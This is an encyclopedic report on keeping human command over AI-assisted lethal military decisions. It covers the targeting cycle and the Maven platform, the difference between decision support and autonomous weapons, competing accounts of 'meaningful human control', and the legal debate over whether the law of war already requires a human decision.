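# Human command over lethal military decisions involving AI: law, accountability and state sovereignty

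## How lethal military decisions are made and where AI enters

Human command over lethal force is the authority of an identified person in a military hierarchy to order or forbid an attack, with responsibility for the order. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work that comes before such an order. Software picks out vehicles in satellite images, proposes targets and ranks the aircraft that could strike them. It also helps to estimate the damage after a strike. Some weapons attack without a person approving each target. In response, many lawyers, campaigners and officials argue that a state must keep people in real command of decisions to kill, because its compliance with the law of war, its accountability and its sovereignty depend on it.

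In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used a targeting platform called Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times what had been possible before the platform existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Each strike followed a sequence of decisions, most of them made well before any aircraft took off.

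### One air strike, from order to assessment

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) manual on joint targeting divides the process behind a planned strike, such as one on an ammunition depot at the edge of a town, into six phases. The Pentagon has since revised this doctrine to give AI a larger role, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Russian news item *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (Life.ru, 2026). The 2018 manual is therefore a guide to how the process is structured, but not to what the Pentagon now lets software do.

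The process starts with the commander's intent, in which the officer in charge of the joint force states what the campaign should achieve, which kinds of target matter most and who may approve what. Here the aim might be to cut off ammunition to enemy units at the front. AI contributes little at this point. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes its use to shape such aims as more an aspiration than a reality, though AI-assisted war games may influence them indirectly.

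Next, analysts find and identify the target. They study the enemy's supply system, locate the depot and open an electronic folder on it, with images, coordinates and a description of what it does for the enemy. Intelligence agencies may vet a site at high risk of being misidentified, but this step is optional under the doctrine because vetting every site would overwhelm the agencies. Staff then validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force). Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.

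AI is used most in this phase. Computer-vision models label objects in drone and satellite footage, and Maven combines the results with other intelligence on a single map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software can also propose people as targets. According to Blanchard and Bruun, a system may flag someone because data on that person's daily habits correlate with the habits of other suspects. Such a correlation is much weaker evidence than a photograph of an ammunition bunker, even if the person and the bunker both appear on the screen as proposed targets.

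In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the depot and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Maven can rank the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. Some commentators expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. Under the 2018 doctrine, a decision to strike where civilians may die must not rest "solely" on a mechanistic or numeric process. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president.

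A military lawyer should be on hand throughout to advise, but does not make the decision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a sequence at Central Command in which the lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes after specialists have matched weapons to targets. Software has begun to appear at this stage too. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition.

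The commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and the staff turn the approved list into orders for particular units. Doubts from the intelligence agencies do not bind the commander; the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting exists to clarify the risk of a strike and not "to reduce or share in" it. In this simplest form of human command, one officer can refuse a strike and carries the risk of approving it. Software leaves that power in place but changes the setting in which the officer uses it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available aircraft and orders the strike, all in one interface. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to be spread across eight or nine systems.

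The aircrew's unit then plans the attack and confirms that the depot is at the location given in the folder and that the enemy still uses it. The unit must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. For targets that appear without notice, such as a moving missile launcher, forces use a compressed version of the process: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. AI can help track the target, and an autonomous weapon can itself identify and attack it. After the attack, analysts assess the damage, again using software that compares imagery, and decide whether to recommend another strike.

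AI has most affected the speed of this sequence and the number of staff it needs. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Georgia Tech (2026) points out that such results rest on procedures for gathering intelligence, weighing options and assessing damage that the American military refined over decades. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

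The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Defense One reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation traced the strike to an outdated record. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that Maven let targets move through the process faster than people could validate them. This may be right, but there is less evidence for it than for the outdated record. Analysts working from paper files could have made the same mistake, and the account doesn't show that a slower process would have caught it. Pentagon policy at the time required people to select every target.

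### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Nearly all the software in that sequence is decision support, which gives people analysis or recommendations, such as proposed targets, but does not itself attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

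With decision support, an officer examines a particular depot and approves a strike on it, whereas with an autonomous weapon the officer decides in general terms and in advance. A commander might send an armed drone to patrol a stretch of road for two hours and attack ammunition trucks. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, but the drone's sensors and software determine which vehicles it hits. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons in the attack phase alone and decision support across the whole cycle. They also point out that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, since some classifications include landmines.

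An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will attack the bus unless something stops it, but if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must still believe the output and act on it. The weapon therefore needs tight limits set before launch and a way to call it off. With decision support, safety depends on the user being able to challenge a wrong answer and actually doing so.

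One machine can belong to both categories, depending on its setting. In the American Patriot air-defence missile's manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, and in automatic mode the system engages on its own. For that reason, Blanchard and Bruun doubt that a fixed line between the two categories is much use at the moment of attack, and suggest looking instead at who does which task and when.

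### In, on and out of the loop

A popular shorthand sorts weapons by a person's place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. A human on the loop supervises a system that can proceed by itself, and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation with no further intervention. The Pentagon uses its own categories, which are semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first two to "in the loop" and "on the loop".

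*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between a human being on the loop and out of the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A commander can switch the gun off, which suggests a human on the loop, but the entry counts it as out of the loop because it reacts far faster than anyone could intervene.

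A more serious weakness is that the labels describe a person's place in the process but not what that person knows, how long they have to decide or whether they can refuse. Israel's Lavender system, which nominated suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as targets, had people in the loop. According to press investigations cited in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), officers spent around 20 seconds on each nomination and often checked only that the target was male. A ship's captain who has studied an empty patch of sea and activates a gun there that will fire by itself at incoming missiles is out of the loop for each shot, but has made a much better-informed decision than those officers. The labels also focus attention on the last moment before an attack. At Minab, according to preliminary findings, the decisive failure was in a database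 that nobody had corrected for about a decade.

American policy avoids the term "human in the loop". Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what counts as appropriate. The directive is being revised under a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, and Senator Gallego (2026) warned that the update might curtail that judgement. Others prefer the term "meaningful human control", but disagree about what it means.

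### Three rules that every attack must satisfy

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets the standard for the decision. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some major military powers, including the United States, have not joined it, but American doctrine contains the same basic rules.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only military targets. The ammunition depot is a military target. The school beside it is not, but it can become one if enemy troops move in, and it may regain its protection if they leave. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan describes a corresponding AI failure, in which a model trained on biased or outdated data mistakes a school for an ammunition depot.

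*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the depot holds a few crates of rifle rounds and stands right next to an occupied block of flats. Destroying it would gain little and might kill dozens of residents, so the commander must not attack it. The rule gives no formula for comparing military advantage with civilian harm, so someone has to weigh them.

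*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take before and during the attack to spare civilians. For the depot, that means checking recent images, choosing a smaller bomb or an hour when the street is empty, and calling off the strike if a bus pulls up outside.

### The argument for human command

With these pieces in place, the case for human command can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

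1. The law of war places duties of judgement on people and on states.
2. Those duties can be met only if a person with authority understands the attack and can change it.
3. Without such a person, no one can scrutinise the decision or answer for it.
4. A state's claim to use force depends on its acting through accountable officials who hold final authority.

Conclusion: states must keep human command over decisions to kill.

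Few dispute in broad terms that the law of war applies to military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that it applies throughout the technology's life cycle, and the U.S. Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow it. Whether the law also requires a human judgement about each attack is a much harder question.

Premise 2 is mainly a factual claim about what people and machines can do, although it also depends on how the duties are interpreted. Human Rights Watch argues that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. The word "only" is the premise's weak point, because a weapon that could tell tanks from buses more reliably than a tired gunner might satisfy the rule of distinction in some settings without anyone understanding the individual attack.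 The premise is also weaker if the people who approve targets tend to do so with little scrutiny, because their involvement then does very little to ensure that the duties are met.

Premise 3 mixes the factual question of whether investigators can reconstruct a decision from records with the legal question of who must answer for it. Khachatryan observes that an algorithm has no legal personality and cannot form intent or stand before a court. But *Warfare* notes that somebody chose to deploy the weapon, and it may be fair to blame that person. A state may also owe reparation even where no individual is guilty. The premise's "no one" is therefore probably too strong.

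Premise 4 is a political claim about under whose authority a state kills, so measuring error rates cannot settle it. A government might trust a system's accuracy completely and still object to a program, or the company that supplies it, having the final say.

One of the four premises can fail while others still hold. A sufficiently accurate machine would weaken premise 2 but not the concerns about accountability and authority. The premises also require different degrees of human command. Premise 2 requires a person who understands the particular attack, while an official who authorises a weapon for a week and never sees a target might satisfy premise 4.

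## What makes human control meaningful

Premise 2 of the argument requires a person who understands an attack and can change it. Diplomats and lawyers usually call this "meaningful human control", which means that a person has enough understanding, time and power over an attack for their decision to determine what happens. The phrase entered politics in 2013, when a small British campaign group used it to criticise a loophole in a ministerial promise.

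### A promise and its loophole

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons, compared this promise with the military's doctrine. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without a supervisor's authorisation. It considered this "entirely legal", provided that the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war, including distinction and proportionality.

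The promise and the doctrine are compatible only if "human control" requires very little. Someone always sets a weapon's parameters before launch, so a government can describe almost any weapon as under human control. In June 2013 a minister repeated the promise in the House of Commons and added that a person always helps set the parameters of defensive weapons with an automatic mode (debate transcript, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, Parallel Parliament, 2013).

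Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters was not enough and asked for "meaningful" control with three elements. The operator and the planners need to have information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects in that place. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. That November, the group's memorandum for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, as an example of control that fails this test.

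In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting the idea of "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate, but they point to an earlier use of the phrase in an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02.

Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that others were leaving out those last two words, so it was no longer clear whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The distinction matters because an air force could control a weapon well, by testing it thoroughly and fitting an off switch, without anyone considering a particular attack. Article 36 accepted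 that one attack may include several targets, but not that one decision could cover a series of attacks that each need separate consideration.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (April 2016), Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a collective definition. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control the attack.

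### Command, control, judgement and oversight

Command, control, judgement and oversight mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Command is authority over an attack and responsibility for it. Control is the power to affect the outcome. Judgement is weighing the reasons for and against an attack, and oversight is watching a system and stopping it if it goes wrong.

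In the earlier example, an armed drone patrols a road looking for ammunition trucks. The colonel who ordered the patrol has command, even while asleep. A technician at the ground station who can switch the drone off has some control, but no authority to decide which trucks it should hit. A targeting officer who considers whether a truck is worth the risk to a nearby farmhouse exercises judgement, but this has no effect if the drone fires before the officer has finished. The operator who watches the video feed provides oversight, but may notice a mistake only after the first missile has landed.

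The most worrying combination for this report's argument is command without control, in which the colonel is formally responsible for a weapon whose behaviour the colonel can neither predict nor alter. Avoiding it does not require a commander to steer every weapon. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that command can secure responsibility without constant direct control, and officers have always given orders to subordinates who then went out of sight. But a human subordinate can notice that a situation has changed and refuse an unlawful order. A machine adapts only as far as its design allows, so its commander must supply in advance much of the judgement that a sergeant would supply on the spot.

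Confusion between these words has also affected diplomacy. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard, observes in the article *The End of the Loop* that American diplomats have sometimes written about control as if it meant manual control. Read that way, the standard would rule out much existing equipment.

### Four accounts of what control requires

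Amoroso and Tamburrini begin by deriving the purposes of human control from three common objections to autonomous weapons. First, machines make errors that a person would easily detect, so a person must act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law of war. Second, programmers, testers and officers may each plead that they played only a limited part, so control must ensure that a court can fairly hold someone to account. Third, they hold that only a moral agent may decide about a person's life, physical integrity or property, so a human being must make that decision.

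To turn these functions into rules, they adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

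Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 4 for defending occupied sites and vehicles against incoming missiles, and level 3 for attacks on targets that planners have already located and chosen. They want more human control over weapons that loiter, learn or swarm, because these are less predictable. They regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control. For similar reasons, they reject a Dutch approach that places control in the planning of an attack, arguing that planning helps little when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity in a place full of civilians.

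Like the loop labels, the scale ranks who does what without measuring how well they do it. An officer who approves software's suggestions without scrutiny at level 2 counts as exercising more control than a careful supervisor at level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add training and design duties, which require that operators receive intelligible information about how the machine processes data and why it proposes a certain action. These duties matter at least as much as the levels, but an outsider would find them much harder to verify.

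Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes explain those actions, as long as the process behind an action responds to reasons and is the person's own. They called this guidance control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to actions that people carry out through machines and propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly blame them for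 its effects.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack tanks, but would want it to hold fire if a school bus pulled up beside one. The tracking condition requires that the weapon would do so. A weapon that would hold fire with nobody operating it is, in this respect, under better control than one whose operator sees the tank as a dot on a screen and misses the bus. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore deny that having a human in the loop is enough for meaningful control. Causing the outcome on purpose is not enough either, because someone can do that without understanding what the system is capable of.

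It is less clear whose reasons the weapon should track. A weapon that carries out a massacre exactly as its commander intended is responding to human reasons. The word "moral" presumably excludes this case, but then engineers must know which reasons are good as well as what the commander wants. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found an ambiguity in current formulations and tried to resolve it so that designers could apply them.

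A third account, Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, spreads judgement over the whole life of a weapon and divides it among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and lay out the operator's screen, and unrepresentative data can make a weapon misidentify targets systematically. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon at all, and can confine it to a certain area, period and category of target. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop its attacks. In some ways operators have the least control of the three groups, because they get tired or overloaded and often can't keep up with the machine, though the public tends to see them as the ultimate safeguard. A commander's limits may be more effective than an operator's last-minute intervention.

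This is a realistic picture of how armed forces work, and it fits the strike on the school in Minab, where the decisive error apparently lay in a database. The danger is that if hundreds of people each contribute a little judgement, none of them may have considered the attack that killed a particular family. As a partial remedy, Roff and Moyes suggest that primary accountability may lie with the person whose actions most directly tie the system together, usually the officer who connects information about a target to a weapon and orders its use. The organisations that built and supplied the system would remain accountable too.

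The fourth account deals with speed. Devitt points out that some systems act too fast for anyone to follow, others do so little for so long that their supervisors stop paying attention, and swarms do too many things at once. Devitt proposes that commanders make their decisions beforehand, in an "advance control directive". Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want or refuse if they lost the capacity to decide.

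Before a mission, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones until a person can follow them. The directive would then set out the system's capabilities, the conditions in which it may operate, and the missions and parameters the commander authorises. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, assign responsibility for each function, and specify the records the system must keep. The commander would need to be free from coercion, know enough and be capable of making such decisions. If staff supplied only facts that suited their own agenda, the commander would not bear full moral responsibility for what they signed.

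Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Research on advance care directives has found that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people foresee the choices that arise. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to functions they can foresee, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point is good, but a machine's constancy can also be a weakness, because a doctor can see that a directive no longer fits the situation and a machine may not. Consent also differs, since a commander would be signing for other people's bodies rather than their own.

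### Five conditions

These accounts rest on different theories, but they overlap enough to yield five conditions that an inspector could check for a given attack:

- **Knowledge.** The person can say what the weapon will attack, what it might mistake for a target and which civilians are nearby.
- **Time.** The person has long enough to examine the information and act on it while it is still current.
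- **Power to refuse.** The person can withhold approval or stop the attack, and the system obeys.
- **Limits.** The area, duration and type of target are narrow enough for the person's knowledge to stay accurate until the attack ends.
- **Authority.** The person holds a position in the chain of command that entitles them to decide on this attack.

The knowledge condition requires more than knowing a weapon's name and purpose. Article 36 gives the example of sensor-fused weapons such as the SMArt 155, a munition that searches a small area for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first object that matches. Heat is only a proxy for an enemy vehicle, since a tractor, lorry or school bus may give off a similar signature. Knowing that the munition is for use against tanks is therefore not enough, but a commander who also knows about this risk and knows that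 no civilian traffic uses the targeted road that night meets the condition.

DiNapoli's test for meaningful control is whether a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. The operator does not need to know in detail how the software works, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but somebody must understand it. If an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets, and even its developers do not understand how it produces such lists, then on DiNapoli's view nobody has meaningful control, however carefully the analyst words the request.

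Some critics consider human control impossible because machines process far more data than any person can check. DiNapoli answers that an orchestra conductor does not need to play every instrument. The comparison is limited because an officer who sees a name and a score on a screen may not be able to notice an error the way a conductor can hear a wrong note.

The power to refuse is the most disputed condition once a weapon is in flight. DiNapoli compares four definitions, by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of academics), the Washington think tank CNAS, Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross. All but the CNAS definition require some ability to intervene. DiNapoli objects that this requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. Ordinary artillery supports the objection, since nobody can recall a shell. A shell is tolerable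 because it flies for less than a minute or so to a place that someone chose, and little can change in that time. The longer a weapon flies and the wider the area it covers, the more its commander needs a way to call it off.

The conditions can therefore compensate for one another to some extent. DiNapoli makes the related point that less human involvement in design, operation or supervision calls for more in another of the three. However, knowledge and the ability to intervene cannot make up for a lack of authority. A well-informed contractor with an abort button may be able to prevent a disaster but has no right to order an attack.

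### Four cases

#### A ship's automatic missile defence

A captain who activates a gun such as the American Phalanx cannot consider each shot, but has had time to consider whether to activate it. The captain knows that the gun will engage fast objects heading towards the ship, and few civilian objects on the open sea fit that description. The gun covers only a small area around the ship, and the captain can switch it off. However, DiNapoli notes that the controllers of such systems may only be able to stop further mistakes after a first one.

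On these facts the captain has meaningful control, and Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat Phalanx as a candidate for level 4. Whether control is meaningful depends on the setting as well as the gun. If the ship enters a narrow strait under a busy air route, or friendly helicopters are returning to its deck, the captain's knowledge of what might cross the gun's path becomes much less reliable, and the captain must set tighter limits on the automatic mode or switch it off.

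#### A loitering munition that hunts for radars

Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack. It attacks a narrow type of target, since few civilian objects emit the signals of an air-defence radar. The problem is how long it can search and over how large an area. A truck-mounted radar driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 700 metres in one minute, but 360 kilometres in nine hours. It might start the day in an empty field and stop in the evening beside a hospital. The radar would still be a lawful target, but the harm to patients might be excessive, and the commander who launched the munition in the morning could not have weighed that harm.

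The same munition could meet the conditions over a desert or an area of sea that the commander knows to be empty. Near towns, it would need a much shorter search or a person to check each radar's surroundings before the strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini's reluctance to let weapons loiter without human approval seems right for populated areas, but their blanket exclusion of level 5 is harder to defend for a ten-minute search over open water.

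#### An officer who approves human targets in seconds

Here software proposes people as suspected fighters, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. The officer has authority and, formally, the power to refuse. This is level 2 or 3 of the five levels, which ranks above the ship's gun. But press investigations reported a pace of 20 seconds per person for Israel's Lavender system, and at that pace an officer would decide on 180 people an hour. Twenty seconds is too little time to find out why the software picked someone, judge whether the reason is good, or check who else is in the building. The officer is in almost the same position as the person who presses a button when a light comes on.

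A brief final check may be enough if analysts have already spent two days on a suspect's file and the officer is only confirming that nothing has changed. The third account is useful here because it covers the whole chain of decisions. But somebody in that chain must have examined this particular person. If the software produced the name and the officer was the first person to consider it, the attack fails the conditions of knowledge and time, whatever the officer's formal powers. An armed force could test its officers' checks by inserting false proposals into the queue during an exercise and counting how many they reject.

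#### A drone that loses its link

An operator launches an armed drone and watches through its camera until the enemy jams the signal. The operator then knows only what the last image showed and can no longer intervene. Human control then depends on what the drone does next, which people decided before launch.

If the weapon turns back or lands, there is no attack to control. If it continues to a bridge that the operator had already selected, it resembles a cruise missile, and the operator's decision remains meaningful as long as the flight is short and the traffic on the bridge is predictable. If it begins to search for new targets on its own, it becomes a loitering munition without a supervisor and must meet the same requirements for area and duration. Devitt's directive suits this case well because it would require a named commander to choose among these options beforehand and sign for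 the choice.

Jamming is common enough in modern war that a commander can't treat a lost link as an unforeseeable accident. If a force lets its drones select targets only when the link fails, the enemy can reduce human control by jamming the link. The commander should therefore launch the mission only if it would be acceptable to run it in disconnected mode from the start.

### The objection that the phrase is too vague

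*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". A rule that nobody can interpret cannot guide a commander and gives a court little to apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons for its success, because governments with different views could all discuss it. But the same ambiguity would let two governments sign the same treaty and continue opposite practices.

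The usual reply is that law is full of open-ended terms. DiNapoli compares meaningful human control to the "reasonable person" standard in accident law, and quotes the law professor Charlie Trumbull, who points out that the law of war already relies on terms such as "all feasible precautions". States work out what these terms mean through practice. Proportionality is just as open and has no formula either, but Devitt notes that international case law has developed a standard for it, that of the reasonable military commander.

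This reply shows that vagueness alone does not disqualify a legal rule. But the analogy is imperfect, because lawyers who argue about proportionality at least agree on what they are comparing, while those who argue about meaningful control often disagree about what people are supposed to control. A treaty could remove much of this difficulty by restoring Article 36's reference to individual attacks and listing conditions like the five above. Borderline cases would still be disputed, such as how many minutes a munition may search, but courts and armies deal with such disputes under existing rules.

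A harder problem is how "meaningful" would acquire a definite meaning. Judges gave meaning to "reasonable" by deciding cases in public and explaining their decisions, whereas governments keep much of their practice with weapons secret. The group Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. Later that year it asked states to explain in detail how they ensured human control over the weapons they already had. Without such disclosures, each government can still decide privately what "meaningful" means, so adding the word leaves it with much the same freedom that British ministers had before.

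## Whether the law of war already requires a human decision

If existing law already forbids states to hand lethal decisions to machines, a treaty on human control would only spell out a duty that binds every armed force today. A military lawyer could already object to a weapon that makes such decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, defends a version of the claim that existing law forbids this. The Pentagon and some legal scholars reject it.

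### What the law clearly requires

Both sides agree on much of the law. It prohibits any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit. Schmitt, a law professor who opposes a ban, used this rule in 2013 to argue against Human Rights Watch that if autonomous weapons cannot meet the legal standards, they are already unlawful and no treaty is needed. The duty to take precautions also binds states that never joined Additional Protocol I, because it is customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

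A 2023 update to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Krass, the department's general counsel at the time, noted that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the US government as a whole.

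A commander who releases a weapon with no idea what might set it off breaks the law on either side's account. The two sides disagree about weapons that their commanders understand well. One side holds that a person must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike. The other holds that a general decision beforehand can be enough if the machine applies the rules reliably after launch.

### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

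Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an ..." to take its main precautions, from checking the target to refraining from a disproportionate attack. Proponents of the textual argument hold that only people can plan or decide in the legal sense, so only people can carry these duties, and that they can fulfil them only by assessing the attack in its actual circumstances. On this view, if a weapon picks its own target, nobody has done what the article requires.

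The first premise is strong. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) observes that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law depends on what human beings decide and do. The campaign group Article 36 similarly told diplomats in its *Remarks to session on 'Possible challenges to IHL'* (2015) that machines calculate but do not make "legal judgements". The ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks but insists that a person must determine whether the target is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to comply with the law. The ICRC (2026) also wrote that the rules on attacks "presuppose context-specific human judgement".

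But Article 57 may assume a human decision-maker without requiring one. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, went through the article clause by clause and found a duty to complete a certain analysis, but no requirement that a human do it. The drafting history does little to settle the question, because the delegations were arguing about rank and apparently took it for granted that the decision-maker would be human. At the conference that negotiated the protocol, Switzerland complained that "plan or decide" might burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibilities, and several other delegations agreed. Most delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where low-ranking officers may have to make grave decisions.

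Jensen argues that the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle are the people who "plan or decide", and that they bear the responsibility. His reading strains the text a little, since a machine is hardly one of "those who" decide, but his argument does not depend on treating it as one. The ICRC itself maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. If so, using an autonomous weapon does not by itself violate Article 57's requirement. The article establishes who must answer for the assessment, which supports premise 1 of the argument for human command, but it leaves open how specific and how recent the assessment must be.

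Much then depends on what counts as "an attack". If a patrol that lasts all morning is one attack, a single decision might cover it. The ICRC instead treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as an attack, and holds that this attack begins when a person activates the weapon. In support, it cites a 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ.

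### The case that existing law is enough

Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, put the opposing case bluntly in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes. Ney argued that the purpose of law-of-war treaties is to ensure that armed forces observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, not to enhance "human control" as such, and that human control is useful only insofar as it helps them do so. On this view, the law regulates conduct and its expected effects without specifying any degree of human involvement, and the same rules protect civilians whatever weapon is used.

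Schmitt adds that critics confuse weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Shooting a prisoner with a rifle, for example, is a crime even though the rifle is a lawful weapon. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher likewise ask whether autonomous weapons can comply with existing norms, which already balance military necessity against humanity.

Long practice also supports this side. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the guns that most navies have used against incoming missiles for decades. If the law required a human decision before every engagement, those navies would have been breaking it all along. The ICRC does not accuse them of this, and it cites such guns, with a human supervisor, as examples of how armed forces limit autonomy to comply with the law.

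A second part of the case is that the commander has in fact decided. Jensen borrows the scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a target through cloud. The pilot has not seen the target, gathered the intelligence or done any legal analysis, but relies on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Such attacks are routine and can be lawful. American policy rests on a similar idea of judgement. According to a Congressional Research Service primer reproduced by Danzin in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the policy requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.

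Ekelhof's F-16 example shows that one person need not make all the judgments. It is less useful for a weapon that searches for its own targets, because a targeting cell, including a lawyer, had already reviewed the F-16's particular target. When a drone finds a truck that nobody knew about, nobody has reviewed that target.

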